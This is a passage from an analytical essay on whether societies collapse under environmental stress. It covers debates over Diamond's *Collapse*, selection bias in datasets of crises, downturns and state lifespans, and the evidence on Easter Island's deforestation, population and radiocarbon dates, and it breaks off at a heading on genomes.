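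Another reviewer, the anthropologist Richard McElreath, worries about overfitting, which means tailoring an explanation so closely to a few cases that it fails on new ones. His worry is justified, because Diamond's five factors allow 32 combinations even if each is simply present or absent, and Diamond has only ten past societies. He also allows for courage, luck and the quality of leaders. With so much freedom, he could have explained almost any set of outcomes after the fact. A proper test would be whether the five factors could identify the failures in a new group of societies.

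### The dispute with *Questioning Collapse*

*Do Civilizations Really Collapse?* (Powell 2008) reports on a four-day seminar in Arizona that set out to analyse and counter Diamond's ideas. Many of the scholars Powell describes felt that Diamond got the past wrong and gave too little weight to culture. The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee then edited *Questioning Collapse* (2009), in which experts on the Maya, Easter Island, Greenland and other places responded to what Diamond had written about their subjects. Because the book mostly takes its cases from Diamond, it is better suited to testing his facts than to showing how often societies collapse or recover.

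The anthropology blog Savage Minds published a long, mostly favourable review of the book. According to the review, the contributors argue that societies change more often than they end, and point out that millions of Maya are alive today. They blame European conquest for much of the destruction that Diamond attributes to other causes. One of them, the historian J. R. McNeill, observes that Norse Greenland lasted longer than any of the modern societies Diamond counts as successes.

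McNeill is right that it is odd to call a Norse settlement that lasted almost 500 years in Greenland a failure while calling a much younger country a success merely because it hasn't ended yet. But the modern countries may last for centuries more, so the comparison can't show that they are doing worse. McNeill's point also doesn't apply to Diamond's older successes. People have lived on Tikopia for about 3,000 years, and the Norse settled Iceland before Greenland and never left.

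Diamond replied in a review for *Nature*, quoted by Savage Minds, that the contributors had let a preference for a positive message about human behaviour distort the history. He wrote that it made no sense to "redefine as heart-warmingly resilient" a society in which everyone ends up dead or most of the population vanishes, or one that loses writing, state government and great art for centuries. He argued that even if people later rebuild, the initial loss is large enough to call a collapse and to study.

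Diamond has a strong case for keeping the word "collapse". Middleton, a critic of the ecocide account, also faults McAnany and Yoffee for at least appearing to suggest that collapse almost never happens. He says that political collapse has happened many times, and that readers could take their book to mean that environmental change is nothing to worry about. McAnany and Yoffee answered Diamond in a letter to *Nature*, saying that writers on collapse persistently confuse profound social change with biological extinction. That is also fair, and the two positions are compatible, because Maya kingdoms can have collapsed, with great losses, while the Maya people survived. But keeping the word doesn't settle what caused the losses, and Diamond's phrase "everyone ends up dead" assumes that the Greenlanders died there, when some specialists think they left.

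The review also drew an ethics complaint from StinkyJournalism.org, a media criticism site, which objected that Diamond had not explicitly told readers that the book attacked his own work. Readers needed to know this to judge how much to trust his verdict, though it does not affect whether his argument about resilience is sound. The Savage Minds reviewer, who discloses sharing a department with one of the contributors, was more troubled by what Diamond left unanswered. Diamond had about 900 words for the book and used some of them to accuse its authors of being uncomfortable with the fact that Europeans conquered the world, even though conquest is their main alternative explanation. The reviewer also found much of the book hard going and thought that Diamond's prose was still clearer.

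### Deforestation across the Pacific

Diamond had already given his best answer on selection in *Environmental predictors of pre-European deforestation on Pacific islands* (2004), in which he and the archaeologist Barry Rolett asked why some islands lost their forests and others kept them. They scored 69 islands, from Yap to Easter Island and from Hawaii to New Zealand, on how much forest each had lost by the time Europeans arrived, and on how far people had replaced native forest with useful trees they had brought with them. Because the sample included islands that had kept their forests as well as islands that had lost them, it avoided selection on the outcome.

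They then compared these scores with nine features of the islands. Forest loss or replacement tended to be lower on islands that were wetter, higher or larger, on those that received more volcanic ash or more dust blown from Asia, and on those with *makatea*, a rough terrain of raised coral reef. It tended to be higher on islands that were farther from the equator, geologically older or more isolated. Most of these patterns make sense, because rain helps trees grow back, ash and dust restore nutrients to old soils, and sharp coral is hard to clear for gardens. Easter Island is dry, cool, low and remote, and gets little ash or dust. Diamond concluded that its people were no more careless than other Pacific islanders, but were unlucky to settle in one of the most fragile places in the region.

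However, the islands are not independent cases. Neighbouring islands have similar weather, and related peoples may have brought the same farming habits to several of them, so 69 islands provide less information than 69 independent cases would. To address this, Quentin Atkinson and colleagues reanalysed 80 locations on 67 islands in *Cultural and Environmental Predictors of Pre-European Deforestation on Pacific Islands* (2016), using methods that allow for shared ancestry and distance. They also added two cultural variables, how intensively people farmed and their customs of land ownership. Only some of the nine environmental features still predicted what happened to the forests. Farming intensity predicted both deforestation and replacement, and there was some evidence that land ownership customs predicted replacement. Cultural ancestry made no difference once the researchers had allowed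 for environment and distance.

The reanalysis therefore supports part of the original result and adds culture, which the original left out. Both studies provide clearly better evidence than a handful of famous islands. They also complicate the contrast between Easter Island and Tikopia, because Tikopia has plenty of rain and receives volcanic ash from other islands. Some of what looks like wise management there may have been luck, which fits poorly with the emphasis on choice in Diamond's subtitle, *How Societies Choose to Fail or Succeed*.

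The outcome in both studies is the state of the forest, not the collapse of a society. An island could lose its trees and keep its people, chiefs and food supply. Rolett and Diamond open their paper by saying that deforestation contributed to collapse on Easter Island and Mangareva, but they don't test that claim statistically. To do so, they would also have needed to record whether the society on each of the 69 islands had collapsed.

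## What do comparisons that include surviving societies show?

The two Pacific studies compared forests, but other researchers have compared the fates of whole societies, including those that survived. Some look at a few societies that faced the same shock, while others collect dozens or hundreds of cases. All had to decide which survivors to include, and any estimate of how often stress leads to collapse depends heavily on that decision.

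### Societies that met the same shock

Around 1200 BC several states in the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades. Tree rings show a deep drought in Anatolia from 1198 to 1196 BC, which may have destabilised the Hittite Empire, according to the review *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present* (2025). The climate then turned cooler and drier, attackers destroyed towns around the region, and the Hittite Empire and the Mycenaean states of Greece collapsed. In *Navigating polycrisis*, Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023) count Egypt and the Phoenician cities, on the coast of what is now Lebanon, as survivors of the same shift in climate. Eric Cline's 2024 book *After 1177 B.C.* describes what happened to the region's societies afterwards.

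If the surviving societies faced droughts as severe as the Hittites did, drought alone can't explain which societies fell. But Egyptian farmers relied on the Nile flood, which comes from rain in East Africa, so a drought in Anatolia did not necessarily mean a drought for them. It is also unclear whether Egypt counts as a survivor. Hegmon and Peeples (2018), in *The human experience of social transformation*, mention a New York Times report that careful planning had failed to prevent the "collapse" of Egypt's empire in a severe drought. The New Kingdom, the Egyptian state of the time, lasted about another century. Researchers will therefore count Egypt as a survivor if their study period ends in 1150 BC, but may count it as a collapse if the period ends in 1050 BC.

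The Little Ice Age, a run of cooler centuries between about the thirteenth and the nineteenth, has left far better written records. The environmental historian Dagomar Degroot began a doctorate expecting to find that the Dutch Republic had shared in the period's famines and political disasters. Degroot recalls in *Little Ice Age Lessons* that work on the logbooks of Dutch ships led instead to the subtler effects of weather on daily life at sea. Degroot came to see the republic as an exception to the general crisis, since its golden age fell in these cold years. Shortly before Degroot finished, a landmark book in the field had listed the Dutch among the societies in crisis. So specialists can disagree about whether a country was in crisis even when the records are good.

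The Ottoman Empire fared much worse. In the 1590s it had the worst drought in its history, while local elites led a series of revolts known as the Celâlî rebellions and the state fought several foreign wars. Between the 1580s and the 1630s, parts of the empire lost at least half their people. The state nevertheless put down the rebellions in Anatolia, and the empire lasted about three centuries after the Ottoman writers who thought it was in decline. Hoyer and colleagues partly credit its irrigation and drinking-water systems and its arrangements for distributing resources to people in need. As with the Black Death, whether this counts as a collapse depends on whose definition is used.

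China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) can be compared with itself at two different times. In the first half of Qing rule, droughts and famines caused little unrest, partly because the government stored grain in public granaries and handed it out in bad years. In the nineteenth century, shocks of roughly the same size were accompanied by enormous violence. By then the population had outgrown the farmland, corrupt officials had let the granaries decay, and far more educated men wanted government posts than could get them. One of these men, Hong Xiuquan, repeatedly failed the civil service examinations before leading the Taiping rebellion of 1850–1864, often called the bloodiest civil war in history.

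Comparing a state with its own past holds the territory and much of the culture constant, but other conditions change over two centuries. The decay of the granaries is a plausible cause because stored grain can keep a failed harvest from becoming a famine. However, this comparison can't separate the effect of that decay from the effects of overpopulation, frustrated candidates, and pressure from Britain and other foreign powers, all of which the later Qing faced in the same period.

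Comparing England and France helps test the role of climate in political upheaval. Both countries had upheavals in the 1640s and 1650s, during the same cold and failed harvests. But between 1789 and 1870, when the climate had improved, France had a series of revolutions and England had none. Looking only at the mid-seventeenth century would suggest a link between cold and revolt that did not hold over the next two centuries.

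Hoyer and colleagues also name some societies missing from De Menocal and Cook's warning about megadroughts, which rested on three famous collapses. The Mughal Empire in India, Ptolemaic Egypt and the Ashikaga shogunate in medieval Japan all survived major droughts. The shogunate resembled the Maya kingdoms in territory and population. Several cities in Mexico and Central America thrived in the same dry conditions that hurt the Maya. These examples show that societies can survive a serious drought, but they are limited evidence about megadroughts because Hoyer and colleagues do not show that each drought lasted for decades, and they concede that repeated droughts may have weakened some of these states before they fell.

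In all of these comparisons, the researcher knew the outcome before looking for the reason. Hoyer and colleagues treat the Ottoman deaths as partly easing the crisis, because they left fewer people competing for scarce land and food. That may be right, but if the empire had fallen, the same deaths would have seemed an obvious cause. Hoyer and colleagues chose the Ottomans, the Qing and the Mexican city of Monte Albán to illustrate how widely outcomes vary, so these three cases can't show which outcome is usual.

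### Historians who went looking for resilience

Much of the recent interest in survivors comes from historians who think their field has concentrated on disasters. The environmental website Resilience reports that a 2021 review of research on climate and past societies found that 77% of studies emphasised catastrophe and 10% emphasised resilience. These figures don't prove bias, because unbiased research would also emphasise catastrophe if most climate shocks had ended that way. To show that the literature is skewed, a critic would need a rough estimate of how often societies survived such shocks, and that is disputed.

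*Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change* (Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues, 2021) argues that the field has many biases and often overlooks how much past climate changes varied from place to place. As an example of careless use of climate data, Degroot recalls a popular book's claim that the Little Ice Age cooled the world by about two degrees Celsius, roughly ten times the actual figure. In *IHS Climate in Context* (2020), Degroot also attributes the focus on catastrophe to selection, because historians have favoured farming empires and the periods when their harvests failed.

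The 2021 article offers case studies of populations that survived and often did well. The Max Planck Society's *Learning from past climate changes*, a press release, lists the five ways in which they managed it:

- exploiting new opportunities
- relying on resilient energy systems
- drawing on resources obtained through trade
- responding effectively to disasters
- migrating to new environments

The last of these, migration to a new environment, can be labelled either a success or a collapse. If the Norse left Greenland alive, as some specialists think, a historian could count them as a success of the fifth kind. Diamond counts their departure or death as a collapse either way. Neither label is absurd, but a writer who calls emptied settlements "collapse" in one book and "resilience" in another will find as many examples of either as the argument needs.

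The press release gives most space to the eastern Mediterranean under late Roman rule, where farming and herding flourished and villages spread during a cold period in the sixth century. This case is poor evidence that societies can survive climatic stress, because the climate there had arguably improved. Winter rainfall had been increasing since the fifth century, which usually helps farmers in a dry region. Mahoney and Goertz's advice to leave out cases where the outcome was never possible applies here too. The case does show that a notorious cold spell was not bad everywhere, and landowners deserve credit for paying for dams and other works that used the extra rain.

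Degroot is open about how the team found its cases. The project began with a small university grant for workshops on the resilience of past communities. Degroot worried that students were picking up "Doomism", the belief that climate change makes collapse inevitable, and wanted to gather counterexamples. After the first workshop, Degroot asked more scholars for examples of resilience, mainly from parts of the world that historians had most often linked to disaster. These cases are therefore also selected on the outcome. If the project had asked the same scholars for disasters, it would presumably have found enough to describe five pathways to ruin. Focusing on regions linked to disaster made the search harder and the finds more interesting, but it did not make the cases a fair sample.

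Researchers often look for cases of resilience. The research network IHOPE, in *Resilience and Persistence of Ancient Societies*, introduces a 2018 study of the Bronze Age Peloponnese by calling such cases necessary "counter weights to simplified collapse archaeology". These cases help correct a one-sided literature, but nobody can use them to estimate a rate of collapse or survival, because researchers choose how many to include.

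One part of the Degroot project did not select cases by their outcome. Degroot and the climate scientist Kevin Anchukaitis compared temperature and rainfall with long series of staple crop prices, covering good years as well as bad, in China, India, the Holy Roman Empire, France, Italy and the Dutch Republic. They found no link between temperature and prices over single years or decades. Unusual rainfall coincided with higher prices only in a few extreme years. Many histories of climate assume that cold ruins harvests and that high food prices then cause unrest, so this could have been an important result.

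The team cut the analysis from the published article, partly to save space and partly because several members doubted it. Those members said that prices don't necessarily follow harvests, and that as markets grew more connected, grain from elsewhere could hide a local harvest failure. Both objections are sound, and the second may also explain why some societies coped. Even so, readers of the article got the hand-picked cases without the systematic comparison, and the success stories look more conclusive than the project's unpublished work did.

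The team tested its case studies against a set of yes-or-no questions, found that many had the faults it was criticising, and revised them. The questions come under four headings: interpreting evidence, connecting events at different scales, establishing causes and estimating uncertainty. None of the headings covers how cases were chosen, so an account can pass every test of evidence and causation and still belong to a misleading set of cases.

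Degroot and colleagues acknowledge that climate change sometimes destroyed past societies, and Degroot adds that adaptation by some groups could make others more vulnerable. Hegmon and Peeples worry that archaeologists have gone too far in treating collapse as normal. They examined 18 major transformations in the US Southwest and the North Atlantic, scoring each for changes in seven kinds of security, including food, health and personal safety. Most were hard on the people who lived through them, though strong local communities seemed to reduce the harm. Their sample is biased in the opposite direction to Degroot's, because they included only changes large enough to make people's lives substantially different. It can therefore show that such changes usually harmed people, but not how often hard times led to them.

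### What the larger samples contain

Hoyer and colleagues belong to the Crisis Database (CrisisDB), a project that aims to move beyond a few well-known cases. Their sample has 169 crises from many regions and periods. For each crisis, they recorded which of 13 consequences followed, such as civil war, assassination, mass death or the break-up of the state, and used the total to measure severity. Some crises had many consequences, others had one or two, and a few had none that the sources mention.

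Environmental shocks and severe crises often did not coincide. The Tang dynasty in China and the Romanovs in Russia fell without any major environmental stress that Hoyer and colleagues could find, while other states survived decades of it. They conclude that the environment never explains these events alone. They think three pressures make a society vulnerable: falling living standards, too many ambitious people competing for elite positions, and a government short of money. The 169 outcomes support the conclusion about the environment better than the one about the three pressures, for which the evidence they give comes mainly from individual cases and earlier research. They say work to measure the strength of the effects is still under way.

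A database of crises leaves out any society that handled a drought so well that historians saw no crisis. In the example of 100 stressed societies, 20 of which collapsed, suppose that 50 had no crisis that a historian would recognize. The database would contain only the other 50, so the collapse rate would appear to be 40% instead of 20%. The missing 50 would also be the best cases for learning how to avoid a crisis. CrisisDB is well suited to studying why some crises end worse than others, but less suited to studying how often stressed societies collapse.

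Large collections also depend on judgements about individual cases that few readers can check. Hoyer and colleagues cite the Sasanian Empire, which ruled Persia until Muslim armies conquered it in the seventh century, as an example of collapse amid a worsening climate. *The Climatic Resilience of the Sasanian Empire* (2025) assesses the evidence more fully and takes the opposite view. It criticises Hoyer and colleagues, among other researchers, for relying on matching dates or on loose remarks about climate and collapse. One disputed case makes little difference to a count of 169, but if a specialist can object to one of the best-known entries, others may be just as doubtful.

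*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites instead of written history. The dates cover 30,000 years and 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics. More dated remains from a period suggest more people, so fewer dates than steady growth would produce suggest a population downturn. The study identified 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. About a third (53) involved a fall of more than half. By the end of a downturn, 40% of the populations were back to at least 90% of their starting level.

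To measure recovery they compared the level at the start of a downturn (b), at its lowest point (x) and at its end (e):

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

If a population falls from 100 to 60 and ends the downturn at 90, the score is 80/50 − 1, or 0.6. A full recovery scores 1 and no recovery scores 0. The median score was 0.64, equivalent to regaining a little under four fifths of the loss. Some recovery was almost bound to appear, because a downturn by definition ends when the number of dates climbs back into the expected range.

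Their main finding is that populations that had more frequent downturns withstood later ones better and recovered more fully. They suggest that people learned from hard times and passed the knowledge on. News outlets reported the result as evidence that hardship makes societies stronger.

The study calculated frequency by taking each downturn's place in the region's sequence (first, second, third and so on) and dividing it by the length of that same downturn. A region's third downturn therefore gets a frequency of 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 6 if it lasted 500, even though the region's earlier history is identical. Short downturns automatically score as frequent, and they also leave less time for a population to fall very far. Some of the link between frequency and resistance may therefore come from this calculation rather than from anything people learned. Dividing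 the number of downturns in each region by the time covered would avoid this problem, but it would leave only 16 regions to compare. That method gives about 1.7 downturns per thousand years for the Cape region of South Africa and 0.75 for Korea.

The choice of regions also matters, because Riris and colleagues left out studies that reported no downturns. They found greater resistance where downturns were more frequent, but a region whose population withstood every shock would have had the greatest resistance and no downturns. Including even a few such regions might have weakened the pattern. They also inferred the shocks from the downturns, 65 of which, out of 154, had no clear cause. The sample therefore can't show how often a shock had no visible effect on population.

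In *Social Resilience to Climate-Related Disasters in Ancient Societies*, the anthropologist Peter Peregrine (2018) compared 33 societies before and after 22 climate disasters to test two theories. The first is that societies cope better when more people take part in decisions, and the second is that strict, well-enforced social norms help most. The results generally favoured participation. This design provides better evidence about survival than a list of crises because it selects societies by the disasters they faced, whether they did well or badly afterwards. But the sample is small, some of the societies shared a disaster and so are not fully independent, and archaeologists can judge political participation only where enough evidence remains of how people were governed.

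Hoyer and colleagues report a similar pattern from 26 settlements in Mexico and Central America. Those with more shared public spaces and works tended to stay at their height for longer. The researchers think collective government made these places more durable, which fits Peregrine's result. But places that lasted longer may also have had more time to build plazas.

### States with known dates of death

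The largest of these collections, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), lists the start and end dates of more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties in about 3100 BC to 2021. Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophic risk, compiled it because earlier lists were old, covered few regions or began only in 1815.

The endings in this dataset include the destruction of whole political orders, but also Rome's change from republic to empire and a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. Kemp says the data would be far more useful if they separated real collapses from changes of ruler. His 2025 book *Goliath's Curse* defines collapse much more narrowly, so the number of endings in the dataset is far higher than the number of collapses in the book's sense.

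Kemp's dataset, the largest on the end of states, omits the Maya and Easter Island, two of the best-known examples of collapse. They are among 30 cases he left out because he could not tell whether they were states or because their dates were too uncertain. The others include the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and the Zapotecs, who built Monte Albán. He also excluded city-states and peoples without a state. These exclusions are sensible for a study of how long states last.

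*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), a study led by Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University, analysed the lifespans of states using a method that biologists use to study the risk of death. The sample was 324 pre-modern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Their risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after they formed and then levelled off. An earlier analysis of 42 empires by Samuel Arbesman had found no effect of age, so an empire was as likely to end at 20 years old as at 200. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that growing inequality, environmental damage, rising complexity or exploitative institutions might make older states more fragile. The pattern of lifespans is equally compatible with each of these explanations.

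Part of the rise could come from how states were selected for the list. Kemp required a state to have institutions that did not depend on its ruler's charisma. A kingdom that collapsed when its founder died would probably fail that test, and very short-lived states also leave fewer records. If many of these states are missing, young states will look safer than they were. This is unlikely to explain a rise that continues for two hundred years, but it could exaggerate how steep the rise is at the start.

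The researchers used pre-modern states because, as an article on Resilience explains, measuring how long a state lasted requires knowing that it has ended. A sample in which every state has ended can show when states were most at risk, but it contains no information about the droughts, wars or plagues that each one survived. A state that lasted 400 years may have withstood ten serious shocks before the last one, or may have faced only one.

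### Survivors that left few records

All of these samples favour societies that historians or archaeologists can see. A peat bog at Slieveanorra, in the hills of northern Ireland, shows what such samples can miss. Officials who surveyed the area in the 1650s classed it as unprofitable common land and "mossy bog", and gave no hint that anyone lived or farmed there. In *Bucking the trend*, Plunkett and Swindles (2022) drilled into the bog and studied the pollen in the peat, which shows when people nearby grew crops and kept animals. Layers of volcanic ash with known dates, including those from eruptions in 1362 and 1845, let them locate the Black Death and the Great Famine precisely in the record.

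Neither the two events nor the colder periods had a lasting effect on how people used the land. The community either escaped or recovered within a generation. By the early twentieth century it had 30 to 40 people, in an area where experts had expected farming to fail whenever the climate worsened. No database of states or political crises would include such a place. But pollen is limited as evidence of survival. A centimetre of this peat took about 18 years to form on average, so a terrible decade could barely show in the record, and newcomers who took over the fields of people who had died would leave much the same pollen.

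Evidence from a single bog cannot show that small communities usually survived. Many others may have disappeared unnoticed, and nobody would know to look for them. Records of small societies are thin, whether they survived or collapsed, so it is hard to say whether including them all would raise or lower the rate of collapse.

### How often does stress lead to collapse?

No one has yet produced a base rate for collapse under stress. Each of the larger samples could at best yield the rate of something else, depending on its criteria for including cases.

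| Sample | A case enters because | Rate it could give |
|---|---|---|
| Hoyer and colleagues: 169 crises | the society had a crisis | collapses per crisis |
| Riris and colleagues: 154 downturns | the population fell below the expected level | deep falls per downturn |
| Peregrine: 33 societies | a climate disaster struck | bad outcomes per disaster |
| Kemp: more than 440 states | the state has roughly agreed dates | endings per century of rule |

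Peregrine's design comes closest to what a base rate requires, but he reports a difference between kinds of society rather than a rate, and 33 cases would give only a rough rate even if he had chosen them at random. Riris and colleagues found that about a third of downturns cut a population by more than half. That figure may well overstate how often a shock has that effect, because it leaves out shocks that caused no downturn. But it could also be too low, because radiocarbon dates are imprecise and blur sudden events, so a deep, short fall can look shallow.

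The evidence is enough to reject the idea that severe stress always or nearly automatically ends in collapse, because the Ottoman Empire around 1600 and the early Qing are clear counterexamples regardless of how historians chose them. It doesn't show that collapse is rare. Degroot told Grist, in *Did climate change cause societies to collapse*, that it would be rare for a whole society to collapse because of climate change. He may be right, particularly if he means that nothing of the society survives, but case studies of societies chosen for their resilience can't establish it.

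A better estimate would start with a list of shocks drawn from tree rings, ice or volcanic ash, and follow every society exposed to them, whether or not it collapsed. *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan* (2026) does something like this for one enormous eruption off southern Japan more than 7,000 years ago. Southern and central Kyushu, nearest the volcano, lost much of their population, and in several areas the local culture disappeared for a long time. Effects elsewhere in Japan varied. Population trends in northern and southern Kyushu already differed before the eruption, and the large villages it was once thought to have destroyed had disappeared earlier.

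Even here the answer depends on the period examined. The sharp losses near the volcano appear in the figures for a shorter period but not for a longer one. A researcher counting collapses across many eruptions would have to choose the period before looking at the results. Otherwise, they could find almost any rate by changing the period.

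## What does the evidence from Easter Island now show, and why has the older story lasted?

A single case can show that something is possible only if it happened as told. The ecocide account of Easter Island combines several claims that researchers can test separately:

- the island lost its forest
- its people destroyed that forest
- their numbers had grown to about 15,000
- most of them died in the 1600s, before the first Europeans landed in 1722
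- the causes of death were war and famine
- the survivors stopped making statues

Everyone accepts the first claim. The others are in varying degrees of trouble, although some of the best-known evidence against them has problems too.

### The forest and what destroyed it

Palms once covered Easter Island, which its people call Rapa Nui, but it was almost treeless by historic times. Even Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, the best-known critics of the ecocide account, write in *Revisiting Rapa Nui (Easter Island) “Ecocide”* (2009) that deforestation and ecological catastrophe "certainly unfolded" there. This point is therefore about as settled as anything in the island's history.

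The cause of the deforestation is less clear. Hunt argued in 2006 that Polynesian rats, which arrived with the settlers, ate so many palm nuts that the forest couldn't replace itself. John Flenley and Paul Bahn, whose 1992 book *Easter Island, Earth Island* was the basis for much of Diamond's account, replied in *Conflicting Views of Easter Island* (2007) that they knew of no evidence that rats ate anything except the fruit. Many palms that were already standing when people arrived should therefore have lived on for centuries. In a second reply that year, *Respect versus contempt for evidence*, Flenley, Butler and Bahn wrote that a closely related Chilean palm may live for more than 700 years, down from the 2,000 given in the first reply. Yet no palms survived into historic times, ecologists have found burnt stumps, and charcoal accompanies the loss of trees in the island's pollen record.

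Flenley and Bahn also note that rats didn't strip Fiji, Tahiti or New Zealand of trees. Diamond made a similar point in 2011, according to SourceWatch's *Easter Island (parable) arguments*. But Rolett and Diamond had found that Easter Island was an unusually hard place for trees to grow back, which weakens the comparison.

The two sides now disagree less than their tone suggests. *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats* (2025) attributes the loss of the forest to both rats and human clearing, and Flenley and Bahn had said since 1992 that rats contributed. They consider the distinction between rats and people irrelevant, because people brought the rats. But it matters if the story is used as a lesson about foresight, since nobody chose to have the palm nuts eaten. Farmers who burned palms to improve poor soil might reasonably have expected some to grow back.

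In the ecocide account, losing the trees also left people without seagoing canoes. Marshall, in *What really happened on Easter Island?* (2026), reports that the island had no large hardwood trees of the kind Polynesians used for ocean-going craft, and quotes Lipo's remark that nobody could make a canoe from its palms. But dolphin bones appear in early layers at Anakena beach and not in later ones, which suggests that islanders became less able to hunt at sea. Both could be true if the settlers' original canoes wore out and the island had no good timber for new ones, in which case the loss of the palms wasn't what left them without boats.

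Drought may have caused some of the damage. Flenley and Bahn accept this possibility but still blame people above all, because the island's vegetation had survived much larger climate changes during the Ice Age. During those earlier changes, it had not also faced axes, fires and rats. A Hungarian news report from February 2026, ma.hu's *Új bizonyítékok cáfolják, hogy mi történt valójában a Húsvét-szigeten*, describes newer work at the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory in New York, where researchers inferred a century-long drought from sediment in a bog and a crater lake. According to the report, the islanders adapted to it. If the drought was that long, it is harder to attribute any hardship of the period to deforestation alone.

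### How many people lived there

Nobody counted the islanders before 1722, so the figure of 15,000 is an estimate that depends on other estimates. One calculation, which Flenley and colleagues cite, assumes that settlers arrived around the year 800 and that their numbers grew by 0.8% a year for 800 years. That growth would multiply the population by almost 590, so about 25 settlers would have had 15,000 descendants.

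Marshall gives about 1200 as the date of permanent settlement, though some researchers argue for earlier, perhaps intermittent, visits from about 800. At the same growth rate, a population would grow only 36-fold in the 450 years from 1200 to 1650. Twenty-five settlers would have had about 900 descendants by 1650, and even 100 settlers would have had only 3,600. Growth could have been faster on an empty island, but a late arrival makes a population of 15,000 much harder to reach.

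Flenley and colleagues use language to defend an early date for the island's settlement. When Rapanui people visited Mangareva, their probable island of origin, in 1926, the two groups couldn't understand each other and had to speak Tahitian. Flenley and colleagues think this implies about 1,400 years of separation, since Māori speakers in New Zealand still understand much of Cook Islands speech after about 700 years apart. But languages change at uneven rates, so this is weaker evidence for a date than radiocarbon. A study of 1,050 living Polynesians' genomes, described in Ancient Herald's *Hawaii and Easter Island likely settled by same Polynesians* (2026), supports the origin in Mangareva.

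Cedric Puleston and colleagues took another approach in 2017, calculating that the island might have fed more than 16,000 people. Their calculation relied on a satellite map of rock gardens, plots where farmers spread stones or dug them into the soil. The stones reduced wind and evaporation and added minerals. Puleston, Ladefoged and colleagues (2018) answered a critical commentary on that work in *Response*.

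Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) made a new map of the island's gardens in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*. They used shortwave infrared images, which are sensitive to moisture and minerals, and trained a computer model on 40 gardens that surveyors had recorded on the ground. The model classified land correctly 82% of the time, compared with about 60% for the older map, which misclassified roads and lava flows as gardens. The new map shows 0.76 square kilometres of gardens, compared with between 4.9 and 21.1 in the older one.

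They converted this area into people with Puleston's figures. In the best case, a hectare yields 5.09 tons of sweet potato a year. Each ton a year provides 2,809 kilocalories a day, and a person needs 2,785. So:

people fed = hectares × 5.09 × 2,809 / 2,785

| Garden area in hectares | People fed in the best case |
|---|---|
| 3,134 (the earlier calculation) | 16,089 |
| 760 (as Davis and colleagues calculated) | 3,901 |
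| 76 (the area they say they mapped) | 390 |

The survey doesn't establish the well-known maximum population of about 3,900. That figure comes from the middle row and depends on an area of 760 hectares, but 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares. Archaeology's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?* also reports the area as 185 acres, or about 75 hectares. With 76 hectares, the same formula gives 390 people, far fewer than the 1,500 to 3,000 whom eighteenth-century visitors estimated, so the survey must have missed most of the gardens or the islanders must have got most of their food elsewhere. If the true area was 760 hectares, the figure of 3,901 stands, but the gardens covered 7.6 square kilometres. That is within the older map's range, so the new map would not have shown that the old one overestimated the area.

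Even if the figure of 3,901 is right, it includes only the people whom rock gardens could have fed. Davis and colleagues add 50% for fish and other crops, but they apply it to an average of about 2,000, which gives 3,000. Applying it to their best case of 3,901 would give about 5,900. They also acknowledge that the modern town and its farms may have destroyed some gardens, and that islanders may not have used all the surviving ones at the same time.

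Other specialists criticised the map itself. Christopher Stevenson, who has studied the gardens for decades, said it greatly underestimates their extent, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Easter Island Did Not Collapse From Overuse of Resources After All*. Critics quoted by Archaeology say it missed known sites on the slopes of a large volcano. Jo Anne Van Tilburg, who directs a long-running project on the statues, said in Live Science's *Easter Island's population never collapsed because it never got that big* that the finding contradicts nearly all the other archaeological literature on the subject.

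The case for 15,000 or more is no stronger. Puleston's figure is the number of people the land could have fed if farmers had cultivated every garden continuously in nitrogen-rich soil. With poor soil, the same method and the same large area give 4,614. Both figures estimate how many people the island could have fed, so neither can show how many lived there.

### What radiocarbon dates show

Researchers can use radiocarbon dates to look for a crash without knowing how many people there were. In 2020 Robert DiNapoli and colleagues used them to estimate when islanders built *ahu*, the stone platforms on which the statues stood. They combined the dates with the order in which builders had added each part and with early visitors' descriptions. Building began soon after settlement, increased rapidly between the early fourteenth and the mid-fifteenth century, and continued after 1722, whereas in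 the usual story it ended around 1600.

*Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, published the same year by Mauricio Lima and colleagues, draws almost the opposite conclusion. Like Riris and colleagues, they used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period, 244 in all, as a measure of population. They found declines lasting several generations, which they call demographic collapses. A simple model that included palm cover and an index of the El Niño climate cycle reproduced both the growth and the declines quite well. They also point out that DiNapoli's curve of building activity, which peaks around 1450, has essentially the same shape as their population curve.

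The two teams therefore disagree mainly about how to interpret the curve. Fewer new platforms after 1450 need not mean fewer people, since platforms last for centuries and each community needs only so many. Fewer dated remains need not mean fewer people either, since archaeologists have less reason to date late material when radiocarbon dating is imprecise for the past 350 years or so. In a later study of ancient DNA, for example, the dates for the skeletons ranged from about 1670 to 1950, although collectors had taken all of them by 1935.

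Part of the disagreement is over the word "collapse", because a decline over several generations is too slow to count as one by Tainter's definition. In *The growth and decline in Rapa Nui's population is a lesson* (2020), Lima rejects both Diamond's ecocide account and the rival theory that the population collapsed only after Europeans came. His co-author Nils Stenseth adds that the islanders did not live for centuries in idyllic balance with nature. They think the island went through several crises.

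DiNapoli and colleagues returned to the question in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021). Approximate Bayesian computation involves simulating many possible population histories, working out what radiocarbon dates each would have left, and keeping the histories that best match the real dates. The team included climate and forest loss in some of the histories and concluded that the population had been resilient to both. Since capable researchers can find either collapse or resilience in such similar data, radiocarbon dates alone probably can't settle the matter.

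### What a genome can reveal about a crash

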